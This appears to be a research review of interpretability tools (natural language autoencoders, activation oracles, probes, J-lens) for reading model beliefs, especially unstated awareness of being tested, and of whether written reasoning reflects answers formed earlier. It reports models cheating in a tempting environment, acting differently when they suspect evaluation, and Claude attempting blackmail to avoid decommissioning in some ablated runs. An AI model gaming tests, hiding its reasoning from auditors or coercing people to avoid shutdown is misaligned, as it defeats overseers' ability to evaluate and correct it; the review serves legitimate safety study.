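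Lek and colleagues identify another gap in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the options, but the two that remain average to zero. For activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and informative statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" settles which is right. On three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims. It still rewards predicting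 the activation, so a false but helpful phrase can still pay off.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 rounds of training in which another model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but when the researchers used this reward throughout training, they became vague and heavily hedged. The researchers also found that longer training can make descriptions worse. For instance, descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out its steps, even while reconstruction was still improving.

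### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description may not reveal what the target model has concluded, because a verbalizer, like a probe, can draw its own conclusions from information about the input that remains in the activation. For example, a verbalizer that can recover "United States" from an activation can infer "dollar" even if the target model has not.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in four experiments. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They used Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, a smaller question set that Karvonen and colleagues later built on.

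The first test used a standard benchmark of questions about facts such as a country's currency. The trained verbalizer for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did the same Llama model when given the text instead of the activations. For Ministral 8B, using the text alone scored higher than the verbalizer, 68% to 61%. High scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

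Next, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat the verbalizer on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could also succeed by recovering the input text and answering from it.

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people, which the verbalizer had not seen. They then gave the target only a person's name and asked the verbalizer about that person. When the biographies followed stereotypes, so that the name hinted at the country, the trained verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it scored 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes more closely than the facts the target had learned. With entirely invented names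 and attributes, it scored zero on every question.

Finally, the researchers reversed the roles and taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should then have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values, but the verbalizer could have learned those values only from its own training.

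These experiments justify distrust of any verbalizer tested only on facts that it could know or infer from the text, but they don't show that verbalizers never read the target's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled biographies, using oracles that had never seen the facts. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained model. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. They also note that a linear probe scored only 25% on a related dataset. Some of the failures may therefore come from activations that barely encode the facts.

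The secret-word test is a stronger reply. The same oracle reads 20 versions of a model, each hiding a different word that appears nowhere in the text. Without the activations, the oracle could not tell the versions apart and could be right at most one time in 20.

Bazzani and Mossing found evidence in favour of NLAs when they asked Qwen3-8B to infer the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions revealed information that Qwen failed to report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions, so a stronger model would not have needed the activations. They also cite a less favourable study, in which several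 tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

An intervention can test whether a description captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the reward rule and changed mentions of reward to penalty. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of adding a random vector. The edit contained no number, so it didn't simply promote the answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through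 Anthropic's public interface.

### When to believe an oracle

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time would still be useful if users could tell which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. The table covers three. In the first, the oracle states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it answers 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. In the third, forced choice, the researchers compute the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 possible words. The last three columns give the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

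| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was no use for judging whether their answers were right. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement was a much better guide. In one pair of samples where the hidden word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

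Forced choice also made the oracles more accurate. Almost every wrong free answer was blank or a generic word such as "secret" or "password", and forced choice produced the right word in a third to a half of those cases. The oracles had evidently extracted more information from the activations than their free answers contained. But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which nobody has when looking for an unknown goal. For such cases, Torrielli and colleagues suggest using agreement or the probability of the oracle's own answer to decide which answers to check first.

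An oracle trained on the model it will audit can also learn not to report what that model hides. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. For the versions trained purely on the word game to give helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a version with the same secret word named it 35% of the time.

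Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse. A linear probe could still recover the missing word from inside the oracle well above chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than undoing it elsewhere, so the oracle seems to have represented the word internally but lost it before the output.

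The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all of the training activations but was rarely the answer to a training question. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the study covers only one base model. Still, the result is a good reason to audit a fine-tuned model with an oracle trained on the original model.

An NLA could develop a similar blind spot, because its reconstructor can learn to supply whatever all the training activations share, even if the description leaves it out. This doesn't always happen, since an NLA that started from a deliberately misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 did mention that model's hidden motive.

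## Detecting an unspoken belief that the situation is a test

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in real use. The prediction can fail if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call a model's belief that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The model has to infer this from the text, much as it infers a user's age, and may never mention the conclusion.

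peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an example of how much the belief can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only lowered it from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from one environment and a few days' work. But a developer who ran only the version with the added sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

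Some models write down their suspicion that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months. One Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

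Unstated suspicions are harder to study because researchers can't look up what a model believed about a scenario. Even if the scenario was a test, the model may have taken it for real. Researchers could ask the model afterwards, but it might notice clues in the full transcript that it had missed while responding, or it might answer dishonestly. They therefore test a readout indirectly, by changing something that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checking whether the readout changes accordingly.

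### Three changes that should move the belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A second model graded every description for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

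That agreement is only about what the descriptions mean. The three changes were meant to test whether the descriptions are true of the model.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports that the measure reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. It was below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let the company use for training.

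The measure flagged two of 50 coding sessions from Anthropic's own use (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These false alarms suggest that the NLA or the grader can fail to distinguish the topic of testing from the belief that a test is under way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise level. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score slightly above 5% is weak evidence that the model believes it is being tested. The scores for SWE-bench Verified and destructive coding are stronger evidence.

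For the second change, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. The steering direction was the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched prompt that doesn't. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA measure rose when they steered towards awareness and fell when they steered away. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may partly have been describing the added direction.

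The third change made the prompts more realistic. For example, one chemistry question originally listed its data and four lettered options, while the rewritten version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized" and asked which of four compounds fitted the data. Rewriting the prompts this way lowered the measure or left it the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting should make a test less obvious, but it also removes the layout of an exam question, so a tool that detected only the layout would have passed this check too.

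Some of the descriptions that counted as aware fit that explanation, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognising the source of a problem is a good reason to suspect a test, but a programmer could recognise a textbook exercise without thinking that anybody was testing them. "This is a safety evaluation context", from the blackmail scenario, is much closer to a belief about the situation.

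The percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test. They depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens and on the rule that one is enough. If 0.08% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, independently of each other, 4% of transcripts would be false alarms:

1 − (1 − 0.0008)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.04

The same sampling can miss a real suspicion. If the suspicion shows up at only ten tokens of a 5,000-token response, a sample of 50 tokens will miss all ten about 90% of the time. This may partly explain why, in the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because even the tokens next to these statements had descriptions that didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or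 conditions.

### Removing the suspicion in the blackmail scenario

In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an office assistant and reads about an executive's affair and its own planned decommissioning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers found "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens readout before Claude had written anything. The readout also included "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (for "blackmail") at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the news of the decommissioning. At the last position before Claude's response, it included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

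These words don't show that Claude intended blackmail. Anyone who read the emails carefully would notice that they could be used for blackmail, even a reader who then decided against it.

To find out whether the suspicion affected Claude's decision, the researchers chose 28 tokens related to artificiality, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". All of them had ranked in the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. The researchers ablated the corresponding lens directions in the middle layers at every token position and sampled 30 responses to each version.

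| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Without the ablation, Claude typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario a test of its ethics. With the ablation, Claude treated the shutdown as real, but in most responses it still refused to blackmail anyone, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test.

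Nanda objects that the ablation may have suppressed words rather than a belief. Claude could decide differently if its written reasoning didn't mention a test, even if its initial belief was the same. Forbidding the model to write those 28 tokens might also have caused a large fall, so the fall from 71% to 3% is weak evidence of a change in belief.

The blackmail attempts are harder to explain this way, and Nanda himself expects that some of the effect is real. Without the ablation, Claude didn't mention a test in about 52 of the 180 responses, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce the 7% rate seen with the ablation, the chance of no attempts in 52 responses would be about 2%:

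(1 − 13/180)⁵² ≈ 0.02

This calculation is rough because the 52 responses weren't a random sample, and Claude may have said nothing about a test in exactly the cases where it had already refused on principle. A better experiment would compare the ablation with a ban on writing the same words and with an ablation of 28 unrelated directions.

Results from Opus 4.6 are mixed on the same question. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found steering against evaluation awareness made the model mention it less but, at least by some measures, had little effect on unstated awareness. That would support Nanda's objection. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to transcripts from that audit, both stated and unstated awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger. They could see this on only three of nine evaluations, because the other six showed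 almost no awareness to begin with.

Even if an intervention removes the belief, the resulting behaviour may not show what the model would do in real use. Steering made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic suggests that assessing whether a situation is a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, including by real users. If so, the steering disabled a safeguard that also works outside tests. The ablation in Sonnet 4.5 has a similar problem, since "fake" and "sham" could also express doubt about whether the emails are genuine, which is a sensible reason to hesitate in a real office.

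### Probes that recognise the look of a benchmark

A linear probe can look for evaluation awareness directly and takes much less compute to run than an NLA. However, it needs examples of the model believing and not believing that it is in a test, and these are hard to find. Researchers have mostly used benchmark questions as examples of the belief and ordinary chats as examples of its absence, and the two look very different.

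*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained its probes partly on 203 direct questions with "Yes" and "No" as options, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated. Another 280 examples showed the model a prompt, such as a request for a lecture on project planning, and asked whether the prompt more likely came from testing or deployment. The text in both sets contains the word "evaluation" or "testing".

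Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of prompts from their purpose in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe the usual way, on benchmark questions and real chat prompts of matching length. She then had another model rewrite real chat prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, so that format no longer predicted the label.

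| Prompts | Usual probe: share labelled as tests | Probe trained on all four: share labelled as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real chat prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Real chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected the rigid template rather than the writing style. Rewriting the chat prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

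The second probe looks much better, but it was tested on prompts from the same four collections as its training data, so it could have learned to recognise each collection. The conversational "tests" were also only opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which contain little to suggest a test. Neither probe labelled any of 920 harmful requests from safety benchmarks as a test. Llama may have treated those requests as real, but a probe that had only memorised its sources would give the same result. Decorrelating the format removes one explanation for a high score, but it doesn't show that the probe detects a belief.

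Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a simpler kind of probe that needs no classifier. Researchers average a model's activations over prompts that announce a test, average them again over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and subtract. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along it. The usual way to grade a model is

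score = max over layers l of |A_l − 0.5|

where A_l is the chance that a random test prompt lies further along the direction than a random ordinary prompt.

Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them in all 36 ways, and used the same tasks with every pair. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of model explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest came from how each model reacted to each wording. With one pair of wordings, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, which would suggest that larger models are much more aware of tests. Changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether awareness rises with size, and both of their results fall within this range.

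The prompts used for grading are also easy to sort by wording alone. A baseline that only counts words separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The formula also makes high scores easier to get, because it takes the best of many layers and accepts a separation of either sign. To test how much this matters, Noël randomly flipped the signs of the differences that make up a published direction, which destroys its meaning. The resulting directions still scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the meaningless directions averaged above 0.2, higher than the published score of 0.190.

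These models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the main analysis, and Noël doesn't rule out that models can represent being in a test. Chaudhary and colleagues had found that awareness of being tested increases with model size across 15 models, and a partial correction for choosing the best layer lowered that correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56.

Heidari and colleagues derived their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts instead of benchmarks. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with a score above 0.7 in the best layer, and random directions did worse. The direction therefore doesn't come from benchmark formats, but the test still compared chats with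 benchmark questions.

They also found that the probe barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than those for random directions. This may be only weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of responses showed no sign of awareness and most of the rest were ambiguous. Steering towards the "evaluator" side made models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Nanda's objection applies here too, since a direction derived from the phrase "AI evaluator" may just make the model more likely to talk about evaluators.

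### What developers measure before release

Anthropic has included internal measures of evaluation awareness in its reports on new models since at least 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* had sections on both probing and inhibiting it. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. It also breaks the results down by turn:

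| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The last two rows allow a rare check of the internal measure against something close to a known answer, because a model that writes that it suspects a test has presumably represented the idea. Excluding the unclear turns, the model stated its suspicion in 1.1% of turns, and the internal measure also detected it in only 0.3%, about a quarter of those cases. The NLA also missed openly stated suspicions in the blackmail scenario. If unstated suspicions are just as hard to detect, the 6.5% figure is too low, though some of those detections will also be false alarms.

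The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. An investigating model with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% figure for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because that measure didn't require awareness to affect a choice.

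cheema's complaint is that the card doesn't say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that treats a scenario as a test and behaves exactly as it would otherwise is much less of a problem than Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment. The score is also a judge's reading of an investigator's evidence, so "connected to a choice" is an interpretation unless somebody intervenes on the awareness and watches the choice change.

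OpenAI reports the same trend in its models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) says the company's checks include fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and agents that search for misbehaviour. It doesn't list a measure of test awareness based on the model's internals.

### When two tools agree

Anthropic's researchers compared the J-lens with the NLA on Opus 4.6. They reduced each lens readout to one number:

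score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

They computed the lens score at the start of the model's turns in audit transcripts. The NLA had flagged 198 of these roughly 94,000 positions. A flagged position had a higher lens score than an unflagged one 85% of the time. This is well above chance, but not enough for the lens to replace the NLA. Because the NLA flagged so few positions, a cut-off that caught 75% of them and 25% of the rest would flag more than 23,000 positions, of which only about 150 would match the NLA's.

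The lens score also passed the three checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used. Steering moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Rewriting evaluations to be more realistic lowered it on all eleven, and the drop was clear on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored above Anthropic's coding sessions, and ten scored above conversations on Claude.ai.

How much a second detection tool adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model suspects a test in 20% of transcripts, and each tool flags 60% of those and 10% of the rest. A flag from one tool raises the probability that the model suspects a test from 20% to 60%. If the tools err independently, a flag from the second raises it to 90%. If they always flag the same transcripts, the second flag leaves it at 60%.

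The J-lens and the NLA are probably only partly independent. The lens ranks tokens by a fixed calculation and can't generate sentences, so agreement between the two makes it less likely that the NLA fabricated the suspicion. But both read the same model's activations, and both could respond to the subject of testing or to the format of an exam question. The lens may rank "fictional" highly in a conversation about novels, just as the NLA flagged conversations about designing evaluations. The three checks can't expose such a shared error, because the researchers repeated them on the same evaluations and transcripts, where responding to format would help both tools pass.

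A check that leaves the format alone would be more informative. The sentence peralice added changes what the model should believe but not the task. Researchers could compare it with a sentence that mentions benchmarks without saying that this task is one. If the readout rose only with peralice's sentence, neither the topic nor the layout could easily explain the increase. If the model also cheated less in runs with a higher readout, its behavior would provide evidence beyond that from tools that all read the same activations.

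## Answers and plans formed before they are written

Researchers can check a readout of a model's answer against the answer it later writes, but they have no such record of whether it suspected it was being tested. To get the readout, they record the model's activations before or during its written reasoning and predict the answer from them. A correct prediction doesn't show that the model had already settled on the answer, since the question alone may have made that answer likely.

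### Yes or no before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement followed from clues about the order of some objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the model's activation at the colon. The probe was a single direction, calculated as the average activation before a "yes" answer minus the average before a "no".

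The probe was evaluated by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" gets a higher probe score than a random question it answers "no". Suppose two "yes" questions score 0.8 and 0.4, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

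The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Every model had its lowest AUC, between 0.69 and 0.88, on the clues about order, which was also the task where written reasoning helped most. On anachronisms, the probe for the smallest Gemma model scored 0.997, although that model answered only 77% of the questions correctly. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have failed to predict many of the model's wrong answers, so this one was picking up whatever led the model to its own answer. That could still be something in the wording, and a text baseline would help check this.

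To see whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers replaced it with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, this changed at most 20% of the answers. They also replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where written reasoning helped least, this changed 52% to 78% of the answers. Later text could therefore still overturn the early answer.

Next, they steered the models towards the opposite answer by adding or subtracting the probe's direction at every token the model wrote. This often flipped the answer. In every combination, it flipped more answers than a random direction of the same length, though the flip rate for random directions levelled off at about 50%. If strong steering leaves a model guessing between two options, half of its answers will flip, so a flip rate near 50% is no evidence that a direction represents the answer.

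The reasoning behind the flipped answers was faulty in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned correctly from it. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, which here means a false detail in the model's own reasoning, not in a verbalizer's description. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which they call non-entailment. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible. Another model graded 200 of the flipped answers and found 47 with only confabulation, 40 with only non-entailment and 108 with both. Reasoning with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from damage to the model.

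The lime example suggests that the steering changed the answer without going through the reasoning. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards one word. Switching the steering off just before the answer would separate this direct effect from any effect through the reasoning.

Results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly any answers.

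### Sums that wait for the written steps

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used arithmetic problems to control how many steps an answer takes. In a typical problem, the model reads "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", then writes out the equations and solves for B and then A. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position. The table gives the highest probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and during the written reasoning.

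| Problem | Value | Steps needed | Before | During |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | 100% |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A | A | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 52.1% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model computed the one-step values before it wrote anything, including values it didn't need for the answer. The longer calculations became reliably readable only while it was writing, even in the second problem, where the equations come in the most convenient order. Nearly all the other models tested showed the same pattern.

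As with letter counting, the probe may have done the one-step sums itself. It could add two separately stored numbers a and b by giving each possible sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

A linear probe can add two numbers, a and b, that the model has only stored, by scoring each possible answer s as 2s(a + b) − s² and picking the highest score. For 2 + 3, the scores are 24 for s = 4, 25 for s = 5 and 24 for s = 6, so the probe picks 5. However, the problems mixed addition with subtraction, and no single linear probe can do both unless the model has already combined the minus sign with the number. The probe's near-perfect accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model did at least part of the calculation.

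The researchers used patching to test how the early value affects the answer. For a problem with B = 2 + 4, they copied in activations from the end of the equation B = 2 + 3 in another run. The final answer changed to match the copied equation in all 2,000 tests. These activations may have carried the digit 3 as well as the sum, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the sum. When the researchers made the same change but forced the model to write its original steps, including B = 6, the answer never changed. The early value influenced the answer through what the model wrote, and the model used the written value when the two conflicted.

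### When written reasoning changes the answer

Most of the questions used by Cox and colleagues needed a single judgement, while those used by Kudo and colleagues needed a chain of calculations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The interpretability company's own summary, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, describes three ways in which they estimated the final answer partway through the reasoning:

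- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model read the reasoning so far and guessed where it was heading.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer from the start, well before the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Smaller models made more use of their reasoning on the same MMLU questions, which is consistent with those questions being harder for them.

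The best probes combined activations from many tokens and averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU throughout the reasoning. Linear probes that read a single token reached only 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that can draw on the whole text has more opportunity to compute the answer itself, so the forced answers are an important check because they come from the model. They too were often right from the start.

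Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can already read its answer, and says this doesn't imply deception. Remarks such as "Wait" appeared twice as often in responses where the probe was less confident, so they weren't purely performative. But individual remarks didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut its token use by 68% on MMLU and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, and the model kept at least 96% of its usual accuracy on both.

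Answers can form early on very hard questions too, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to predict news events. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to answer with an empty reasoning section, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56% and 64% of two other sets. Some of the mismatches may be random variation, because repeated runs with reasoning don't always agree either. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the most common answer accounted for between 30% and 66% of runs, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

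Reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model had considered, so more reasoning about them couldn't help.

A model is likely to settle on an answer before writing out its reasoning when a single forward pass does about as well as the written reasoning would. The question may be easy, or the model may lack the information it would need to improve its first guess. An early answer is less likely in multi-step arithmetic, where the model needs each written result to work out the next step.

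As models get better at reasoning without writing, they should form more of their answers before writing them. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They had two Qwen3 models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. When they changed one of the partial products, the sum changed to match 66% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model but only 46% of the time in the 14-billion-parameter one, so the larger model relied less on the numbers it had written. The experiment covered only one task and two models.

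Written reasoning that contributes little to an answer can also leave out what determined the answer. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the smaller forecasting model's prompts. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary repeated runs. In 79% of these 107, the output of a probe trained to predict whether a forecast would be correct still moved in the same direction as the forecast. The probe could show that something had changed, but not which article was responsible.

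### When the chain names a step the probe can't find

Hong and colleagues also compared the bridge entity that a model writes with the one a probe can decode. They asked three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters two-hop questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", and prompted them to name the bridge entity before answering. They had trained the probe on single-fact questions to decode the answer at the last token of the subject. They applied it to "Hailey Bieber" in the question and again in the model's first written step.

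The probe and the written reasoning both identified the correct bridge in only 11% to 16% of cases. In 32% to 54%, depending on the model, the reasoning named a bridge that the probe didn't find. In 17.5% of Llama's cases, the probe found a bridge that the reasoning didn't name. For example, Llama wrote that PopCap Games developed the game "Plane Crazy", while the probe found the correct developer, InnerWorkings.

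When a model names a bridge the probe can't find, it hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut to the answer, though Hong and colleagues suggest it has. The model did write the name, so the activation just before it must have favoured the name's first token. The model may have retrieved the bridge one token after the tested positions, or represented it in a form the probe couldn't read. The probe will also have made some errors, since its accuracy on held-out data was 83% to 91% across the study's tasks.

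An intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the models to make their written reasoning match the probe, then looked at the questions on which the match had improved. Before this training, replacing the bridge entity's activation on those questions changed the output 61% of the time. The measure counts any change in the output, including one caused by damage, but if the models had used a shortcut that ignored the bridge, the output should have changed much less often.

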